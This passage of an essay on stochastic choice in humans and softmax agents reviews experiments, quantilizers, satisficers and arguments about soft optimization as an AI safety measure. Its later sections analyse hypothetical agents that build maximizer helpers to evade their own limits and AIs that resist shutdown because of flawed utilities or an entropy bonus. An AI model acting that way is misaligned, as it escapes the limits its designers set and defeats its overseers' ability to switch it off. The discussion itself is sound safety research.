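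These results don't rule out independent slips at each click, which would also produce different answers within seconds, or tastes that change that fast, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. But a softmax agent that slips should do so most often when the options are close in value, and the students did not. One question offered a sure 17 tokens or an even chance of 17 or 18, an average difference of half a token, or about 2.5 cents. Only 6% of the students gave different answers to it when the repeats were far apart. If all the students were softmax agents with the same temperature, it would have to be about 0.13 tokens. At that temperature, more than 6% of them would vary on a hard question only if they valued its two lotteries within half a token of each other. Yet between 39% and 51% varied on each of the four hard questions, where the average payouts differed by up to 7.25 tokens.

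Later work supports the main finding. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment and again found that people varied their answers. Neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain this. People randomized more when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chances of very good and very bad outcomes, favored different choices. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tracked people's mouse movements and also found that people varied their answers, both when a question was repeated in a row and when the repetitions were far apart.

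### Paying for a coin flip

In one of the spaced repeats of each question, Agranov and Ortoleva also let the students pay one token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin between the lotteries, and 29% of the students did so at least once.

An agent with shifting tastes should never pay for the coin, since it can take the lottery it likes better at that moment. An error-prone agent might choose the coin by accident. The coin is most attractive to an agent that wants to hedge between the two lotteries and doesn't mind whether it or the coin does the randomizing.

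By contrast, the agent Pitis describes values making the choice itself, so it should vary its own answers and refuse to pay for an outside device. The students who bought the coin therefore acted more like the people in *Deliberately Stochastic*, who prefer a mixture of outcomes to either outcome alone. Someone who varied their answers but never bought the coin could have had either motive, or might have seen no reason to pay for something they could do themselves.

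People also randomize when no fee is involved, and not just when they are nearly indifferent. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva held one option fixed, made the other steadily better, and let people randomize at every step. Most people randomized in most of the questions, over wide ranges of values. In *Why Do People Prefer Randomisation?*, Permana compared four explanations for choosing a mixture. The two with the most support were that people prefer the mixture itself and that they can't tell two options apart unless the difference is large enough. Someone who can't tell the options apart might want to get better at it, while someone who prefers the mixture would have no use for that ability.

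### Offering a chance to revise

An agent whose randomness is error should want to correct its mistakes when it sees them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, a chance to do that.

Participants first looked at six rules from decision theory and said whether they wanted each one to determine choices for them. If the researchers later selected a rule for payment, it would determine a real choice for anyone who had adopted it, and the others would choose for themselves. Participants then answered 33 questions by choosing between lotteries. The researchers had picked these questions because people often break the rules when answering them. Finally, participants saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had adopted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

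Around 85% of participants adopted each rule, and they were no less likely to break it than those who didn't adopt it. When participants broke a rule they had adopted, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the inconsistency in place in 37%.

The rule closest to our question is consistency, which requires that someone who has chosen one lottery over another always do so. Following it would remove the randomness from repeated choices, so adopting it resembles setting one's temperature to zero. Of the participants, 85% adopted the rule, and 46% of those then broke it. In the 52 violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule 79% of the time and never simply dropped it. But consistency does not ensure good choices. Someone whose first choice was a slip would repeat it every time, whereas choosing by argmax would correct it.

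Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wanted to be consistent, while most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers on purpose. The two results may be compatible. The students knew that they would answer the same question three times, so they could use the answers to hedge. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw their inconsistency only afterwards, next to a rule they had already adopted. Nielsen and Rehbeck also say that their experiment can't identify a preference for randomization.

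The result is less clear for the independence axiom, which an agent with an entropy bonus violates. In the laboratory, 83% of participants adopted the axiom, and three quarters of those broke it. They changed their choices to fit it in only 34% of violations and left them unchanged in 47%. They may have disagreed with what the axiom required, or just found it hard to follow because it involves mixtures of lotteries.

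Some participants may also have revised their choices because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. Only about 10% of participants adopted these opposite rules, and when they broke one, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the real rules. That is reassuring, but the check failed in a later online study of 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations for both. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to find out whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

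Even a clear wish to revise a choice doesn't show whether the original choice was an error or a way to save effort. The revision screen spared participants much of the thinking by showing them which choices conflicted and why. Someone who had skipped that thinking to save effort would also want to revise once they saw the answer.

### Raising the stakes

If people limit their thinking to save effort, they should think harder when a right answer is worth more. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people 100 red and blue balls on a screen. Either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and people had to pick the option that matched the number of red balls. In different rounds, a right answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their chance of winning $40.

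There was no time limit, and hurrying didn't let people leave early, so anyone could have counted the balls. Very few counted precisely. People became more accurate overall as the reward rose, which would not happen if they always saw the screen with the same amount of noise. The choices of 81% of participants fitted some cost of attention without a significant violation.

An error-prone softmax agent that knows what its options are worth also becomes more accurate as the difference in value grows, so higher accuracy alone does not prove that an agent is economizing on thought. Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments distinguishes the two better. People first choose between a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one worth, for example, 40 points if there are 49 red balls and 55 if there are 51. Finding out which is better hardly seems worth the effort. The experiment then adds an option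 worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This makes it worth looking closely, and people who find 51 red balls should take the risky option they had previously ignored.

This effect can be large. Under the formulas in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, if each unit of information takes 12 points off the agent's payoff, the agent never picks the risky option when the only alternative is the safe one, but picks it about half the time once the new option is added. But adding an option can never make an agent more likely to pick an existing one if the agent has shifting tastes, a fixed amount of noise in its perception, or softmax choice with fixed utilities. Dean and Neligh found that adding the option did make people more likely to pick the existing one, which is strong evidence that people adjust how much they think.

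But people don't adjust it as a softmax agent with a KL cost would. Under that cost, the log odds of a right answer rise in proportion to the reward, so someone who is right 55% of the time for 5 points should be right 83% of the time for 40 points and 98% for 95. People typically responded less strongly than this. They were also better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, whereas a KL cost doesn't depend on how similar two pictures look. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), also concludes that people respond to incentives but that their costs are not proportional to the information they use.

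### More than one kind in the same person

These experiments suggest that the reason for people's randomness depends on the task, so the same person could be random for different reasons at different times. When people judge a screen full of balls, they save effort. When they choose between two lotteries that each have some advantage, many like to hedge. When they see that they have broken a rule they believe in, they often decide that they made a mistake.

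There is also some evidence that people have a stable tendency to randomize or not. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of the research, reports that the desire to randomize in one kind of decision is correlated with the desire to do so in others. But even someone who likes to randomize will sometimes slip or stop thinking early. A person who could change their temperature might therefore want to lower it for some decisions and keep it the same for others.

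None of these experiments offered people a lower temperature. With an artificial agent, we could make the offer directly.

### A test for artificial agents

Take an agent that picks the option worth 1 over the option worth 0 in 73% of cases. We can offer it three changes to how it will make the same choice later:

1. Argmax for free. The agent always takes the better option, and we supply any extra computation.
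2. Argmax at a price. The agent always takes the better option, but has to supply the extra computation itself.
3. Argmax with the same entropy. The agent always gets an item worth 1, but the item comes in two identical copies and the agent picks between them with odds of 73 to 27. Its entropy stays at 0.58. We again supply the computation.

The formulas for each kind of agent predict these gains and losses per choice.

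| Agent | Free | At a price | Same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Shifting tastes | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.31 | −0.31 | +0.27 |
| Information cost | +0.38 | −0.31 | +0.38 |

Each kind of agent should respond differently to the three offers. The error-prone agent should accept all three. The agent with shifting tastes should refuse all three if its tastes shift the way thirst does, but if the shifts are changes in its values, it may prefer to steady them. The agent with an entropy bonus should accept only when it can keep its entropy, and the agent with an information cost should refuse only when it has to do the thinking.

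The agent's answers will be random too, so if each offer covers only one later choice, we would need about 200 offers to be fairly sure what it prefers. The test is much quicker if each offer covers more choices. With ten, the agent accepts 94% of the time when the change gains it 0.27 per choice and 4% of the time when the change loses it 0.31 per choice.

The test also assumes that the agent foresees its own randomness. A Q-learner does not, so it accepts an offer to switch to argmax with no penalty half the time. We could detect this by offering the agent a tiny reward for choosing almost at random in ten later decisions. All four agents in the table would usually refuse, but the Q-learner would accept about half the time.

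If the agent stores its values where we can read them, we may be able to learn part of the answer without making any offers. Once the agent has learned what the two items are worth, we can look up the value it gives to a menu containing both. A value of 0.73 indicates error, 0.62 an information cost, and 1.31 either shifting tastes or an entropy bonus. A value of 1 means the agent ignores its own randomness.

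An agent with mixed motives would give answers in between. If it follows Fudenberg and Strzalecki's formula, its gain from free argmax is 0.69κ − 0.31, so we can work out its κ from the most it would give up for the change. At κ = 0.5 it gains only 0.03 from free argmax, so it would hardly care about the first offer. It would usually take the third, because it gains 0.32 if it can also keep its entropy.

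## Whether an agent that keeps its temperature would still build a maximizer

An agent with an entropy bonus would refuse to become a maximizer if it lost more in entropy than it gained in utility. But it might still build a separate maximizer to do its work, in which case keeping its own temperature would make little difference to what happened in the world.

That would disappoint people who hope to make AI systems safer by having them optimize less hard. They worry that optimizing hard for a slightly wrong goal can go badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the chosen team will probably play worse than its height suggests. Harder selection can also lead to options so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal.

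A soft optimizer is an agent built to favour good options without always taking the best one. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a default distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the institute where Taylor worked, the expected harm is then at most ten times that of acting on the default, because the quantilizer picks no action more than ten times as often as the default does.

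Someone still has to supply a default that is safe enough. Training a quantilizer at all is also an open problem, according to a proponent of risk-averse AI in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

### Satisficers and their helpers

The satisficer, a simpler soft optimizer, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent can easily reach that level by turning itself into a maximizer. Whatever plan the satisficer has, a maximizer with the same utility function would expect to do at least as well, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. If rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer would find that easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

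This shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it must, because either choice is acceptable if its present plan already reaches the level. A commenter gave an example in which it must. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. To raise that to 9, she has to rewrite herself as a maximizer, who would refuse the 9 and get 10.

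Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss, though she would then act like a maximizer anyway. She also wouldn't need to if her utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips, because she would expect 8.5 either way. Armstrong replied to this second suggestion that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximizer.

One commenter thought the bigger problem was that a satisficer would build a maximizer, not that it would become one. Often a simple way to get enough of something is to make a helper that gathers as much as it can, and the helper could keep going after the satisficer had enough. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that can't change its own code could still do this, and that the helper might not need to be a maximizer to be dangerous, giving the example of a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips.

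### Agents with an upper limit

In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described an agent that wants to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. It has a reason not to become a maximizer, since that might push its expected utility over the upper limit.

Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the one it picks will be its utility. Always picking the higher number gives 2/3 on average, and picking at random gives 1/2. If the limits are just below and just above 1/2, the agent can pick at random but can't maximize. If they are just below and just above 2/3, it has to maximize, but only because of where the limits happen to be.

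Armstrong's third policy is to pick the higher number when both are above 1/2, and otherwise to pick at random. No natural utility function makes this the best policy, but it suits an agent whose limits lie around the policy's average. Armstrong gives that average as 19/48. This is too low, because picking at random averages 1/2 and the policy never does worse than that. Armstrong's sum uses 1/3 as the average of the higher of two numbers above 1/2. The correct value is 5/6, which makes the policy's average 25/48. The argument still holds with limits around that number.

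A follow-up post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, gives another example. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. One will be removed at random, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. It can get exactly 5 by planning to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. No maximizer would follow this plan, because the preferences are circular. But every fixed plan based on a consistent ranking of the three actions misses the target range, averaging either 3.3 or less, or 6.7 or more.

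The upper limit makes the difference. A satisficer has only a lower limit, so anything a maximizer would choose is acceptable to it.

An agent with an upper limit on its expected utility can still use extreme methods. If it wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1, it can follow a plan that gives it a utility of 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. For example, it could build a maximizer and use a weighted coin to decide whether to switch it on. Armstrong accepted in the comments that an agent free to mix maximizing with deliberate inefficiency isn't really better than a satisficer.

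*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a related agent that starts with a target range for its expected total and works out a new range for each action and each situation that follows. Even if the agent starts as a satisficer, it can acquire upper limits along the way, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

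### A softmax agent with a helper

For example, an agent with an entropy weight of τ = 1 chooses among ten options at every step, one worth 1 and nine worth 0. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Under the softmax formula, the agent picks the good option 23% of the time. It values each step at 2.46, of which 0.23 is utility and 2.23 is entropy, so it values its whole future at 24.6.

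If the agent hands all its later choices to a helper, it loses its entropy bonus. The entropy of a choice among n options is at most ln n, so the agent gives up at most τ ln n per step. With a discount factor of γ, that comes to at most

τ ln n / (1 − γ)

in total, which here is 23. The agent therefore prefers to delegate whenever the helper would add more than 23 to its utility from the outside world.

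A maximizer facing the same ten options would earn 10 in total, which is 7.7 more utility than the agent gets by itself. But the agent would lose 22.3 in entropy by handing over its choices, so it would keep them. For the agent to hand them over, the maximizer would have to do something the agent can't, such as work faster or in many places at once. If it earned 3 per step, it would earn 30 in total, and the agent would hand over the choices.

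The bound rises slowly with the number of options, and a million options would raise it only to 138. It doesn't rise with the amount of good a helper could do, so if utility has no upper limit, a capable enough helper will exceed it.

The agent may not have to give up its entropy either. Suppose it lets a maximizer make every decision that affects reward, while it presses one of ten buttons that do nothing. Its temperature stays the same but now affects only which button it presses. Pressing them at random gives it an entropy bonus of 2.3 per step, and the maximizer adds a reward of 1, for a total of 33. That beats the 24.6 it gets alone, even though this maximizer can't do anything the agent couldn't. The agent would even accept a helper that earned only 0.16 per step, less than the 0.23 it earns for itself, because pressing the buttons completely at random gives it a larger entropy bonus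 than acting alone.

Even an agent that would rather not delegate may do so eventually. If delegating is worth 5 less than carrying on, an agent at T = 1 that has only those two options delegates 0.7% of the time. After 100 such choices, there is a 49% chance that it has delegated at least once, and it might be unable to undo the delegation.

The other kinds of softmax agent would respond to a maximizing helper much as they would to switching to argmax themselves. An error-prone agent would want one, so preventing it from editing itself achieves little if it can still write a program to act as the helper. An agent with an information cost would also want one if it doesn't count the helper's thinking as its own. An agent with shifting tastes would refuse a helper that follows its average tastes, but would lose nothing by using one that could see its current tastes.

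### Counting the helper's entropy

Designers could make the entropy bonus cover the helper's choices as well as the agent's. The agent would then prefer its helper to be a softmax agent at T = τ, for the same reason it prefers to be one itself.

That may not make the helper much softer in practice. A powerful helper is likely to face large differences in utility, and enlarging every difference has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A helper at T = 1 choosing between a plan worth 1,000 and one worth 980 picks the worse plan about twice in a billion choices. The helper could also maximize wherever the outcome matters and get its entropy from trivial choices, such as how to word its messages.

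Adding up the entropy of every helper would also give the agent a reason to build as many helpers as it could. A thousand helpers that only toss coins would add 693 to its score at each step.

### Limiting how much utility there is to gain

Suppose instead that utility at each step always lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 1 and ten options, the agent gets a bonus of τ ln n ≈ 2.3 per step by choosing at random. No helper can earn that much, so the agent will never give up its choices completely. The same holds whenever τ ln n is greater than the range of utility.

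But an agent that values entropy so highly is not much use. The one in the example took the good option only 23% of the time. At τ = 0.1, with one option worth 0.5 and nine worth 0, an agent takes the good option 94% of the time and values each step at 0.506. It would hand over to any helper that could earn 0.51. At either weight, the agent could also keep its entropy bonus by pressing idle buttons while the helper worked, so the limit on utility would not prevent that kind of handover.

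A helper with bounded utility could also cause trouble. In a 2011 post, Armstrong imagines such a maximizer obsessively counting the paperclips it already has, because all it can still gain is more certainty about how many there are.

### Making helpers rare in the default

MIRI's answer to Armstrong's argument is that a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the default distribution, however much utility it expects from the maximizer. *Embedded Agency* cautions that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two points are compatible, since the protection comes from the rarity of the action and not from any wish to remain a quantilizer.

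An agent with an information cost also has a default, but it reacts differently to a rare option with a large payoff. It chooses by the softmax rule with a default, which Zhang (2026) restates in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. The table applies that rule with λ = 1 to a helper that the agent would build by default once in a million choices, and assumes that all other options are equally good.

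| Extra utility from the helper | Softmax with a default | Quantilizer, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

The quantilizer can raise an option's probability at most a hundredfold, while the softmax agent can raise it as far as the payoff justifies. For an option with default probability q, the penalty for choosing it with certainty is λ ln(1/q), or 13.8 here. If the penalty applies only to the agent's own choice to build the helper, and the helper then adds 2 per step at a discount factor of 0.9, the total gain of 20 exceeds the penalty.

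Repetition weakens the quantilizer's protection. If it has a 0.01% chance of building the helper on each choice, it has a 63% chance of building it at least once in 10,000 independent choices. MIRI notes Taylor's earlier finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The protection also requires a default that makes helpers rare. A default copied from software engineers might not, since starting a program that optimizes something is an ordinary part of their work.

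Developers already use a KL penalty of this kind when they train language models on human feedback. The usual objective rewards answers people prefer and penalizes divergence from the model's starting distribution (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when such a penalty protects against errors in the reward. If the errors are light-tailed (huge ones are extremely rare), the best policies can reach any level of real utility under a weak enough penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn enormous rewards but are no more useful than the starting model.

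For example, raising the helper's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the agent wrongly values the helper at 1,000, this change appears to gain it 10. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might not be.

### Whether softmax weakens the arguments about argmax

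Alex Turner's LessWrong post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) led to an argument about whether replacing argmax with softmax would make an AI safer. Turner was concerned that an agent that searches every possible plan for the one its evaluator rates highest will find plans that fool the evaluator. Even if people spent 5,000 years checking each plan, one plan might impair their judgement and make them rate it extremely highly.

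Wei Dai replied in the comments that an AI that doesn't use argmax would lose a fair fight, such as economic competition, to one that does. Another commenter answered that nobody will build useful general AI on argmax. Errors in a forecast compound over time, and an agent that takes the highest of many uncertain estimates is partly selecting for noise. On this view, handling uncertainty correctly leads to something like softmax.

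Wei Dai then asked which of the standard arguments would fail if softmax replaced argmax. An AI with a flawed utility function might expect far more utility from staying on than from obeying an order to shut down. If the gap is 10 and T = 1, the AI disobeys 99.995% of the time. The gap also tends to be largest when the most is at stake, which is when randomness would be needed.

Softmax can make disobedience more likely than the utilities alone would suggest. If 1,000 plans keep the AI running, one shuts it down, and the AI rates them all equally, it stays on 99.9% of the time. An entropy bonus also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If it makes no choices after shutdown, it loses up to 23 units of utility by the earlier calculation, even if it expects no other utility from staying on.

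Softmax has a better case when the problem is a plan that the agent overrates. Suppose the agent rates a million plans equally, except for one that it mistakenly rates 10 higher. Argmax always picks that plan, while softmax at T = 1 picks it only 2.2% of the time. Another commenter on Turner's post gave the example of using the language model GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling from the model should produce something reasonable, but searching for the highest-scoring text would probably produce the word "good" over and over.

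With N otherwise equal plans, this protection fails once the agent overrates the bad plan by more than about T ln N. If the agent overrates it by 20, softmax picks it 99.8% of the time.

Softmax is also not the ideal response to uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows that one plan is worth 1 and has rough estimates of 1,000 others, all really worth 0. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the highest estimate averages about 3.2, so argmax almost always picks a worthless plan. But softmax at T = 1 picks the good plan only about 0.2% of the time. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were, and that such plans are usually worth about 0, would shrink its rough estimates toward 0 before comparing the plans, and could then use argmax to pick the good one.

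*Embedded Agency* recommends this kind of correction in principle, but notes that it is often too hard to compute and depends on the agent's assumptions being right. When the agent can't make the correction, softmax may be a useful stopgap.

The commenter who favoured softmax also argued that uncertainty about the distant future would make small flaws in a utility function matter less, and that long plans would converge on "empowerment", roughly the ability to influence what happens later, whatever the agent's goals. Many of the standard arguments warn about agents that seek influence whatever their goals, though the commenter thought this convergence was good news. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier power-seeking results from optimal agents to others, including softmax agents, satisficers and quantilizers.

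Turner preferred to avoid searching all plans. A commenter had pointed out that an agent can predict what would happen if it chose its plans by a particular method, and that it would reject argmax if it foresaw being led to a plan that fooled it. An agent that knew it badly overrated a few plans might refuse to set its temperature to zero for the same reason. But Wei Dai doubted that limiting the search would be enough, because people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams and cults.
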